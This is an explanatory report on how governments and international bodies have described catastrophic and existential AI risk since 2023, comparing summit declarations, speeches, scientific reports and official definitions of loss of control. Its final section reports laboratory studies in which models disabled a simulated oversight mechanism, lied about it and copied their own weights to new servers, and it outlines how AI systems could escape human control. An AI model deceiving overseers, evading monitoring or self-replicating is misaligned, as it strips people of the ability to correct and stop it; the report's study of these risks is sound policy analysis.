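# How governments have described catastrophic AI risk to the public since 2023

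## What official communications are and how to read their framing

Since 2023, governments have told the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause harm on a very large scale. The warnings have come from presidents and prime ministers, parliaments, intergovernmental bodies such as the United Nations, and safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. An official communication is any text or speech that one of these bodies addresses to the public. Most official communications about very large harm concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They range from one- or two-page statements that heads of government sign at a summit to the European Union's AI Act, a law of more than a hundred articles.

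Official communications can describe AI in sharply different ways. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a name that would reflect the technology's "limitless opportunities" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was heading towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was near "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

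Both leaders had dealt with some of the same people. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, signed the American order along with Trump and five other technology executives. Amodei also spoke to Burnham two days before the British warning. Nine weeks of further progress in AI probably explain little of the gap, most of which comes from what each leader chose to talk about.

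### Frames

Scholars of political communication call this kind of choice framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Someone who frames an issue can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and propose a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it picked out civil wars abroad as a problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. Not every frame has all four parts, and a single sentence can contain several.

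A speaker's omissions can matter as much as what the speaker says. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians debated whether to respond to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with war soon, or with sanctions first and probably war later. No leading figure argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so by the usual standards of journalism it was not news. As a result, few people came to favour it, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up.

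Names can also close off an argument. Drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, Entman argues that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. A government that renames a technology or an institute is competing to make its own term the widely accepted one.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing, which Brugman (2025) sets out in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. In equivalency framing, a speaker words the same fact differently. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble, to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same result, 22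 percent did.

In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some considerations over others. Entman cites work by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock, who found that a majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question emphasized civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health.

Official warnings about AI nearly always work by emphasis, because few of them contain a number that could be restated in an equivalent form. This makes their effects harder to measure. Brugman reports the objection that emphasis framing overlaps with neighbouring processes, such as drawing attention to a topic in the first place, so an experimenter cannot credit the whole change in opinion to the frame. Equivalency framing has a similar problem, because the choice of wording can itself convey information. A speaker who reports that two-thirds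 of voters back a policy, when "a third oppose it" would be just as true, hints at a preference. Trump's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", is close to a pure case of equivalency framing. Stanciuc points out that Trump's order gives the term the definition that US law already gives "artificial intelligence". The two terms cover the same machines, but the new one makes the speaker's attitude clear.

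Entman states that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, who may hold views that override it. Only experiments or surveys can show whether the frame influenced them.

Officials also don't invent their frames from nothing. In the wider debate about AI risk, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe three stories in circulation:

- Some people fear existential risk, the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. They want strict limits and international coordination.
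- Accelerationists see AI as an engine of growth, and regulation as the threat.
- Critical scholars of AI point to harms already under way, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers.

Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one manifesto for each story, which is thin evidence. Their criticism that all three stories treat the future as settled also fits the critical scholars poorly, since Oldenburg and Papyshev say that the scholars' manifesto presents AI as something communities can reshape or refuse. The criticism may fit governments better. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise an earlier study in which Bareis and Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and used the uncertainty about its future to argue for political leadership.

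### Five kinds of official text

A good deal of what a text can contain depends on who wrote it, for whom and why.

A head of government who gives a speech wants attention and needs nobody else's signature. Burnham could warn of a tipping point without giving a probability, and announce a new cabinet committee on the same occasion. Summit declarations need every signatory's agreement, so drafters keep to sentences that rivals can accept. Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which came out of the first international summit on AI safety, but getting such broad agreement meant making it non-binding. A refusal to sign is sometimes the clearest message from a summit, as when Britain and the United States stayed out of the Paris statement in February 2025.

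Scientific assessments have a different purpose. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit, and a large group of outside experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes it. They review the research for policymakers, try to indicate how certain they are, and do not recommend particular policies. They state that the report does not necessarily represent any government's views, and a government can back an assessment one year and ignore it the next. Papers from safety institutes are closer to policy because the institutes' staff work for the state. Burnham's warning drew on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, and he asked the institute to publish it the same afternoon.

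Laws and executive orders have to be specific enough for officials to carry out. In Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gives the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days for their work on the secure deployment of frontier models. A speech doesn't need such detail. Strategies are looser than laws because they are mostly written to argue for a programme, and they tend to describe the problem it would solve.

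Parliamentary reports come from people whose job is to check the government. Committees take evidence and criticise, while research services explain and stay neutral. Even neutral staff choose how to frame a subject, though. The White House put the word "promoting" in the title of Executive Order 14409, while the Congressional Research Service titled its guide to the order for legislators *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

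### Three classes of risk

Official texts usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse, malfunction and wider social effects. The *International AI Safety Report* uses these categories, and *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament, covers many of the same dangers.

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI, for example by cyberattack or biological weapons. Malfunction is harm that nobody intended. It ranges from a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from ethnic minorities, one of Rough's examples, to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily regain control. Wider social effects, such as lost jobs or dependence on a few companies, can follow even when the systems work properly and nobody misuses them. The *International AI Safety Report* groups these effects under "systemic risks", which can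 be confusing because EU law uses the same term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Classifying the risks matters because each class suggests a different remedy. If the danger is a criminal with a chatbot, filters and policing look like the answer, with no apparent need to slow research. If the danger is a system that people cannot correct, policing users does very little. Mass unemployment would be a matter for finance ministries. The classes also overlap, since a biased diagnostic tool is a malfunction in one clinic but a social injustice across a whole health service. Rough also records continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, so a government that puts one class first is taking a position in that dispute.

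### Six questions for any official text

Counting hopeful and fearful words is a poor way to compare such documents. Entman warns that coders who add up positive and negative terms treat all of them as equally prominent and miss how they hang together. It is more useful to put the same questions to every text:

1. What harm?
2. How large?
3. Who or what causes it?
4. How likely is it?
5. On what evidence?
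6. Who should act?

The questions about harm, cause and actor correspond to three of Entman's four functions. The fourth, moral judgment, has no separate question because it usually shows in how an author names the cause, as in "malicious actor". The questions about size, likelihood and evidence come from ordinary risk assessment and help readers check whether a warning has any support.

Rough's summary of misuse is a fair test of how to read framing because it is four sentences long and doesn't promote a policy. The harms are clearly cyberattacks and weapons that might include an engineered virus, and the cause is clearly people. In this account, AI amplifies existing threats by "making it quicker and easier for anyone to stage an attack at scale", and it could help "malicious actors" with weapons.

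The passage describes the size of the harm only as "at scale", so a reader can't tell whether an engineered virus would cause a few infections or a pandemic. On likelihood, Rough writes only that AI "can" amplify cybercrime and "could" help with weapons. A reader might infer that cybercrime is the nearer danger, but that would be a guess. The passage's only reference supports a different point, that commercial AI systems tend to include filters against harmful content. Rough adds that the filters are not infallible but doesn't say who should improve them.

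So the passage clearly answers two of the six questions. The gaps are a minor fault in a short neutral briefing, because a parliamentary library should not tell ministers what to do. They would matter far more in a law, or in a speech asking the public to accept heavy burdens. The passage is neutral but still has a frame. Someone who read only those four sentences would conclude that AI is dangerous because of bad people, and would look to police forces and software companies for help.

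### The main documents, 2023 to December 2026

- 26 October 2023: Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, gives a speech on the risks of AI in London.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which Trump rescinds on 20 January 2025.
- 1 November 2023: 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- 17 May 2024: Bengio's group publishes an interim version of its scientific report.
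- 21 May 2024: ten countries and the EU adopt the Seoul Declaration.
- 1 August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: a United Nations advisory body publishes *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
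- 29 January 2025: the first full *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- 11 February 2025: the Paris AI summit ends with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.
- 14 February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- 10 July 2025: the European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- 23 July 2025: the US government issues America's AI Action Plan, which contains nearly a hundred federal actions by the count in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025).
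- 26 July 2025: China presents its Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- September 2025: China publishes version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs a state law on transparency in frontier AI.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in the Federal Register.
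- 3 February 2026: the second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- February 2026: governments endorse a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the order on terminology, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).
- 12 October 2026: the House of Commons Library publishes Rough's briefing on AI safety.
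- 30 November 2026: Burnham calls for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

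## "Catastrophic" and "existential": how official texts name the size of the harm

Officials mostly describe the scale of harm AI could cause as either "catastrophic" or "existential." A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties or the collapse of essential services, from which humanity could still recover, while an existential risk is one of irrecoverable harm. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

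A government can prepare for a catastrophe partly by planning its response, and it can learn from one disaster before the next, but only prevention helps against extinction. An official who uses "existential" is therefore asking people to accept more caution in advance, usually on thinner evidence, than one who uses "catastrophic". Governments used the two words in quite different ways within a few weeks in 2023.

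### The extinction statement

The starkest wording came from outside government. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, issued by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, announced that scientists and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

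The organisers deliberately kept the statement on extinction risk to one sentence. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that, in a preamble, they said people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and that they wanted to open up discussion. The statement's brevity made it easy to sign and quote, but it left out most of what a government would need to act, such as how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is and how soon it could happen.

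The signatories called extinction from AI a priority "alongside" nuclear war, which gives the two the same rank but doesn't mean they are equally probable. The Center for AI Safety's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the one people had signed.

In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She had just said that AI would improve healthcare and boost productivity, and she introduced the quotation with a warning not to underestimate "the very real threats". She gave no probability and mentioned no doubters.

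Von der Leyen's remedies had little to do with extinction. She wanted Parliament to adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had already proposed, and she called for an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. She also offered AI start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models, which would not reassure people who feared that more capable models might end humanity. She seems to have used the statement to add urgency to a programme she would have put forward anyway.

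### Sunak's speech and two British papers

The British government had itself used the word "existential" earlier that year. The forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* reproduces an official summary of a meeting between the prime minister and the heads of AI companies. In that summary, the risks discussed ranged from disinformation and national security "to existential threats".

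By the autumn Sunak was more careful. His Royal Society speech of 26 October, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), began with weapons, terrorism and crime. He then turned to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could "lose control of AI completely", and quoted the extinction statement in full. The statement doesn't mention loss of control; Sunak made that link himself. He immediately added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over the risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

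Sunak argued that leaders had a duty to respond however unlikely the danger, because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it. That argument supports doing something but doesn't settle how much. He announced a state institute to test AI models and promoted the coming summit at Bletchley Park. He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That may have been reasonable in 2023, but anyone who took the word "extinction" literally would have expected more than research and diplomacy, and his reassurance might have left others wondering why he had raised the subject.

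Sunak had attributed the claim to others, but The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* presented it as his own warning. It also repeated the change in wording from "alongside" to "same scale".

The UK Government published its own analysis in three parts around the same time, and *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists them. Two of the parts deal with the worst cases. Officials wrote the first, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, to inform the summit. The Government Office for Science prepared the second, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), with help from more than 50 experts. Both carry a notice that they are not government policy.

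In the annex, officials wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose "an existential threat". That is a modest claim, because a danger can be impossible to rule out even when there is no evidence for it. They added that many experts thought the threat "highly unlikely". To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and prevent anyone from switching it off.

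"Highly unlikely" is ambiguous. The annex includes the probability yardstick used in British intelligence assessments, where the phrase means a 10 to 20 percent chance. That would be a very high risk of extinction. Elsewhere in the annex, officials describe the same experts' view as "very low likelihood", so they probably meant "highly unlikely" in its everyday sense.

A note at the end of the annex defines existential risk as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse". Including societal collapse makes the definition much broader, because people have rebuilt after past collapses, and another could be only catastrophic in the usual sense of the word. City AM's *No10* left out societal collapse and told readers that AI could "wipe out the human race".

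The two papers also use different words for the same danger. According to the UK Government annex, a model poses an existential risk only if it is given or gains "some control over systems with significant impacts", such as weapons or finance. The discussion paper uses almost the same sentence and examples to give the condition for loss of control to be "a catastrophic risk". The UK Government paper also reports many experts' concern that loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic". Most definitions would count a permanent loss of human control over the future as existential, but the officials used the milder word, "catastrophic".

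A week before the summit, the British government had not settled on a word for the size of the harm. The paper for summit delegates used the milder word, and an annex used the stronger one. The choice may have been diplomatic, or two teams may simply have had different habits.

The annex's third route to "catastrophic or existential risks" is overreliance, in which people hand critical systems over to AI until they can no longer do without it. A failure of those systems would be a catastrophe if people restored the old ones after a terrible year, but it might be existential if nobody could restore them. The choice between the two words is hard because officials could not tell at the start of the failure which outcome they were facing.

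### The Bletchley sentence

On 1 November, six days after Sunak's speech, governments agreed the declaration at Bletchley Park. They described the size of the harm in one sentence of the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and nearly every phrase in it makes agreement easier:

- "There is potential for": the signatories accept a possibility, without a probability or a date.
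- "serious, even catastrophic, harm": "serious" is the main claim, and "even" pushes "catastrophic" to the far end of what might happen. They define neither word, so no number of deaths would settle whether a harm had been catastrophic.
- "either deliberate or unintentional": a government that worried only about terrorists could sign this, and so could one that worried about machines that people can't control.
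- "stemming from the most significant capabilities of these AI models": the danger comes from what frontier models can do. The signatories blame no company or country, and don't mention competition between them.

The sentence creates no obligations. The declaration's commitments come elsewhere and are mostly promises to study and talk. Signatories resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing international bodies, to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. They accept that national approaches may differ. They assign frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourage them to be open about their plans. The declaration sets no limit on training, no threshold for stopping and no duty to report.

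The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The drafters certainly knew them, since the British prime minister and the Commission president had both quoted the extinction statement in the previous two months. They may have left the words out so that 28 countries, including China, India and the United States, could agree on the text. It's also possible that no delegation proposed them.

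The Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm is vague, but it was useful. Sunak had said he wanted the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks, and in this one rival governments accepted that AI might do catastrophic harm, even if no one intended it. After that, it was harder to dismiss an official who raised the possibility as repeating the fears of a few companies.

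### Harris's argument

On the day of the declaration, the US vice president, Kamala Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, made a case at the American embassy in London for using "existential" more widely. She started from the usual meaning. People speak of the existential threats of AI, she said, because such threats "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She then asked her audience to consider people whom AI was already harming. She made much of the argument through rhetorical questions, but it runs roughly like this:

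1. An existential threat endangers the existence of something.
2. That something need not be humanity. It can be a person, a family or a democracy.
3. AI already causes harm of this kind. A faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan. An abusive partner threatens a woman with fake explicit photographs. A young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. AI-made falsehoods leave people unable to tell fact from fiction.
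4. So these harms are existential too, for the people and institutions that suffer them.
5. AI safety must therefore cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

Premise 2 fits ordinary English, since people talk about an existential threat to a company or a football club without confusing anyone. Premise 3 is shakier. Losing a healthcare plan can kill a man, but the young father and his family are still alive, terrible as the injustice is. Harris first said that such threats "feel existential" to many people, then asked whether they were not in fact existential. The second claim is different, and she offered no further argument for it.

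The bigger problem arises when people drop the words "for him", as they would in everyday use. "Existential for him" refers to how much of one life a harm destroys. In the extinction debate, "existential" also refers to how many lives are lost, including those of all the people who would otherwise be born later. Suppose a legislature banned AI systems that pose existential threats and meant the word as Harris did. The ban would cover a benefits program that wrongly cut off one pensioner, and legislators who also wanted to single out human extinction would need another word for it.

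Her conclusion doesn't depend on the wider meaning. Wrongful imprisonment is a good enough reason for a safety institute to study facial recognition, whatever the harm is called. Someone could reject premises 2 to 4 and still accept the fifth, and would probably be right to do so.

In her speech, Harris used "existential" to widen concern to other harms without playing down the threats to humanity. She called those threats "profound", said they demanded global action and put them first in her definition of AI safety. But if other officials had copied her usage, the word would no longer have distinguished extinction from other harms.

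Harris was already using "existential" loosely in her first paragraph on the subject. She gave two examples of threats to humanity's existence, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger "the lives of millions". Millions of deaths would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive. Both examples also involved people misusing AI. She did not mention Sunak's extreme case, in which people lose control of the AI itself.

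### The case for keeping the words apart

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, took the opposite view in *Catalyzing Crisis* (June 2024). The report criticized the inconsistent and sometimes interchangeable use of "catastrophic" and "existential", and proposed distinguishing them by how well states could respond.

On their scale, an emergency requires a local response and a disaster a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, has effects that are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged", and causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. The biological weapons Harris described would count as a catastrophe, but the wrongful imprisonment of a father, which she also described,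 would fall outside the scale.

Their main reason was practical. They argued that public debate had split between present harms such as bias and "cantankerous" disputes about extinction, and that national security officials were overlooking the dangers in between. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, set off a financial meltdown or trigger an accidental exchange of weapons. They also judged these catastrophes less speculative than extinction, with the necessary capabilities closer to development. The American government already treated such dangers as priorities, and officials could work on them even if they thought talk of extinction was nonsense.

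A scale based on states' responses is probably a better guide for a defence ministry than Harris's speech. But it means the same event could be a disaster in a well-run country and a catastrophe in a badly run one, because the category depends partly on how well the state manages the event. Drexel and Withers accept something like this, since they consider AI catastrophes especially likely to start in China, partly because of the Communist Party's record of mishandling crises.

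Separating "catastrophic" from "existential" risk can also lead to existential risk being neglected. CNAS advises security officials to concentrate on catastrophic risks, which it calls "manageable". It does not give anyone the job of watching for existential risks, even though the British annex suggests that both could begin in the same way.

### Seoul and after

The main commitment ministers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 used a third word, "severe". Ten countries and the EU had signed a leaders' declaration the day before, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In that statement, the ministers agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit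 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported.

"Severe" is milder than "catastrophic", but the ministers at Seoul tied it to things a laboratory can check. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of a model helping to build biological and chemical weapons, and MLex (2024) reported another, a model that develops ways to evade human oversight. The Seoul wording is more useful than the Bletchley wording to a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company can test whether the model gives useful help with a weapon, while nobody can test in advance whether a harm will be, in Bletchley's words, "even catastrophic".

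The Seoul agreement is only a plan to agree on thresholds, and its phrase "without appropriate mitigations" leaves a great deal to whoever decides which safeguards are appropriate. Sixteen AI companies made a parallel promise in Seoul to set the points at which they would consider risks "unmanageable", as a UK Government press release put it, so developers would make the first judgment on that question. The Seoul wording was more specific than Bletchley's, but fewer great powers signed it. MLex reported that China, which had signed at Bletchley, attended the ministers' meetings in Seoul but did not join the agreement.

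Disaster planners continued to use the word "existential". In *Hazards with escalation potential*, written for the UN's disaster-risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) looked for hazards that could grow into "global and existential catastrophes". Experts working with the International Science Council had identified ten hazards that could escalate worldwide, and treated AI and climate change separately, as processes that could create other hazards or make them worse.

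The US Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency asked for an assessment of "global catastrophic and existential risks". The resulting report, RAND (2024), covered AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Listed with these hazards, AI looks like one more item for emergency planners, and the phrase sounds much less dramatic. The phrase also leaves open which of the two words fits AI.

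The two terms were apparently still in official use together in 2025, when outside experts prepared a further report on "global catastrophic and existential risks" for the UN office UNDRR. This is weak evidence that "existential" was returning to official language, because some of the experts came from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and could be expected to use the word, and they were writing for specialists. Their report doesn't show that any head of government went back to "existential" or "extinction" in 2025 or 2026. Burnham's phrase in November 2026, "a dangerous tipping point", suggests a change that would be hard to reverse but doesn't specify the size of the harm. Someone could use it whether they feared a catastrophe or extinction.

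## Loss of control: the definitions and the reasoning behind them

Burnham tied his tipping point to AI systems that could build themselves without human control. Officials have had as much trouble defining loss of control as naming the size of the harm. In ordinary English, a driver who skids on ice for two seconds has lost control of the car and then regained it. Some official definitions would arguably also count an AI system's brief escape from its operators as a loss of control, but the best-known one would not.

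The choice of definition matters to AI companies because some of them now have legal duties that depend on it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's law on frontier AI lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The playbook searched AI research and other safety-critical industries for a common definition that people could act on, and found none.

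### The *International AI Safety Report*

Britain does much of the work of producing the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. The British safety institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, and a British government department publishes each edition, but outside experts decide what the report says. In his foreword to the May 2024 interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to the experts' complete independence.

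Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version of the report, and 96 to the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025. More than 100 contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. Governments nominate a panel that advises on the drafts. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim version and the first edition. The 2026 panel has nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities.

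The team also published two shorter updates in late 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explained that one report a year could no longer keep pace with the field. The first update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management.

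The definition of loss of control changed with each main version. In the interim version, it meant that "society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced general-purpose AI agents" (AI systems that plan and act with little supervision), even after people could see they were doing harm. In the first full edition, it meant that one or more AI systems were no longer under anyone's control and there was "no clear path to regaining control". In the second, it meant that the systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

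The latest small change in wording affects which cases count as loss of control. The 2025 wording depends on whether people know of a clear path to regaining control, while the 2026 wording depends on how costly regaining it would be. Suppose a government could get rid of a runaway system by switching off every data centre in the country for a week. The 2025 wording excludes this case because the path is clear, but the 2026 wording includes it because the cost is enormous. A case with an inexpensive fix that nobody had thought of yet would count under the 2025 wording but not the 2026 wording. The glossary of the 2026 edition still has the 2025 wording, so people can quote either one from the same document.

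*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) supports the newer wording on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks, which call for a more urgent kind of emergency response. But the 2026 definition is broader than that. A weak AI model that had copied itself beyond recall would meet it and might never be more than a nuisance. Bengio noted in 2024 and again in 2025 that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does accept in a footnote that an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to catastrophe.

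### Other official wordings

The American wording is older. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Trump has since revoked, covered large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of how a model might do so, which CNAS (2023) reproduced in a commentary on the order. The third, after weapons and cyberattacks, was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This describes a capability, so the order could cover a model that had never evaded human control.

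The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show they are following the AI Act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes in full the code's definition of loss of control, which is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The drafters list deception, self-replication and misalignment (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what people intend) among the possible sources. According to *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the safety and security chapter applies to companies that provide the models and does not cover AI systems, the finished products that contain them.

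Bengio helped write this definition too. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names him as one of three chairs who drafted the chapter, along with Marietje Schaake, who also advised on both full editions of the scientific report. The two definitions probably differ because a company checking a model before release needs to notice early signs of trouble, whereas scientists reviewing the worst cases can use a narrower term.

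A third wording connected with Bengio appeared in September 2026. He co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts that the UN General Assembly set up. Under the definition in the panel's first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they can't reliably "direct, constrain or stop" it. This definition is close to the EU's and does not specify whether people can get control back.

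Bengio's own language varied that month. In a magazine article, he called recent incidents a "preview" of losing control (*AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio, 2026), which fits even the narrowest definition because a preview comes before the event. A week later, The Korea Times reported him saying that humanity was already losing control of the technology (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He may have meant society's control over AI as a whole, but a reader who knew only the 2026 definition would have understood the claim as far more alarming.

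British parliamentary researchers have not settled on a definition of loss of control. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, which a peer had requested after the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The researchers put "loss of control" in quotation marks and describe how it might happen, but don't define it exactly. They report that RAND, in a study for the government, recommended that governments agree on a clear, shared definition. In the summary of her Commons briefing, Rough discusses control mainly by describing the debate over whether anyone could control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans.

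### Four points of comparison

The table sets the definitions side by side. "Not stated" means that the wording leaves the matter open.

| Text | Must harm occur? | Must control be irrecoverable? | Must the system act against instructions? | Does gradual surrender of decisions count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 (from CNAS) | No | No | No, but it must involve deception or concealment | No |
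| Interim report, 2024 (Bengio) | No | Not stated | No | Yes, as a contributing cause |
| First edition, 2025 (Bengio) | No | Nearly: no clear path back | No | Yes, as "passive" loss of control |
| EU code, 2025 (from *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*) | No | No | No | Not stated |
| Second edition, 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | No | Yes, or extremely costly to regain | No | Only in a separate category |
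| Lords briefing, 2026 (House of Lords Library) | No | Not stated | No | Yes |
| UN brief, 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | No | No | No | Not stated |

None of the texts makes harm part of the definition of loss of control. Control is a power that people have over a system, and they can lose it before any harm occurs, just as a car with failed brakes is out of control before it hits anything. The interim report says explicitly that a lack of control is not harmful in itself but raises the risk of various harms.

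None of the definitions requires an AI system to disobey, either. A system could escape control by doing exactly what someone told it to. In the first edition, Bengio described a person who instructs a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. The system obeys that instruction and is then beyond everyone's control, including that person's. When Bengio described the incidents of 2026 in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, however, he stressed that AI agents had acted "against instructions".

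The definitions differ mainly in how they treat recovery and the gradual surrender of control. The second edition is the strictest on recovery and puts gradual surrender in a separate category. It is also the most recent official review of the science as a whole. An official who relies on it could truthfully say that an event was not a loss of control, while a colleague who uses the UN wording could conclude that it was.

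### The argument that control could be lost

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would allow a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. They discuss oversight alongside these. It deserves a premise of its own, because a dangerous system that its operators switch off in time is still under control. The argument then runs as follows:

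1. Some AI systems will gain capabilities that would let them undermine human control.
2. Some of these systems will use those capabilities against human control, either because training gave them goals that nobody intended or because someone told them to.
3. Safeguards and oversight will not keep up well enough to detect or stop this in time.
4. People will have put the systems in places where this matters, or the systems will be able to gain access to such places.
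5. So people could lose control of AI systems and be unable to regain it except at extreme cost.

The capabilities relevant to loss of control include long-term planning, deception, evading oversight, persuading people and self-replication. Bengio and colleagues report crude versions of several of these in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers when asked about it. In the same study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

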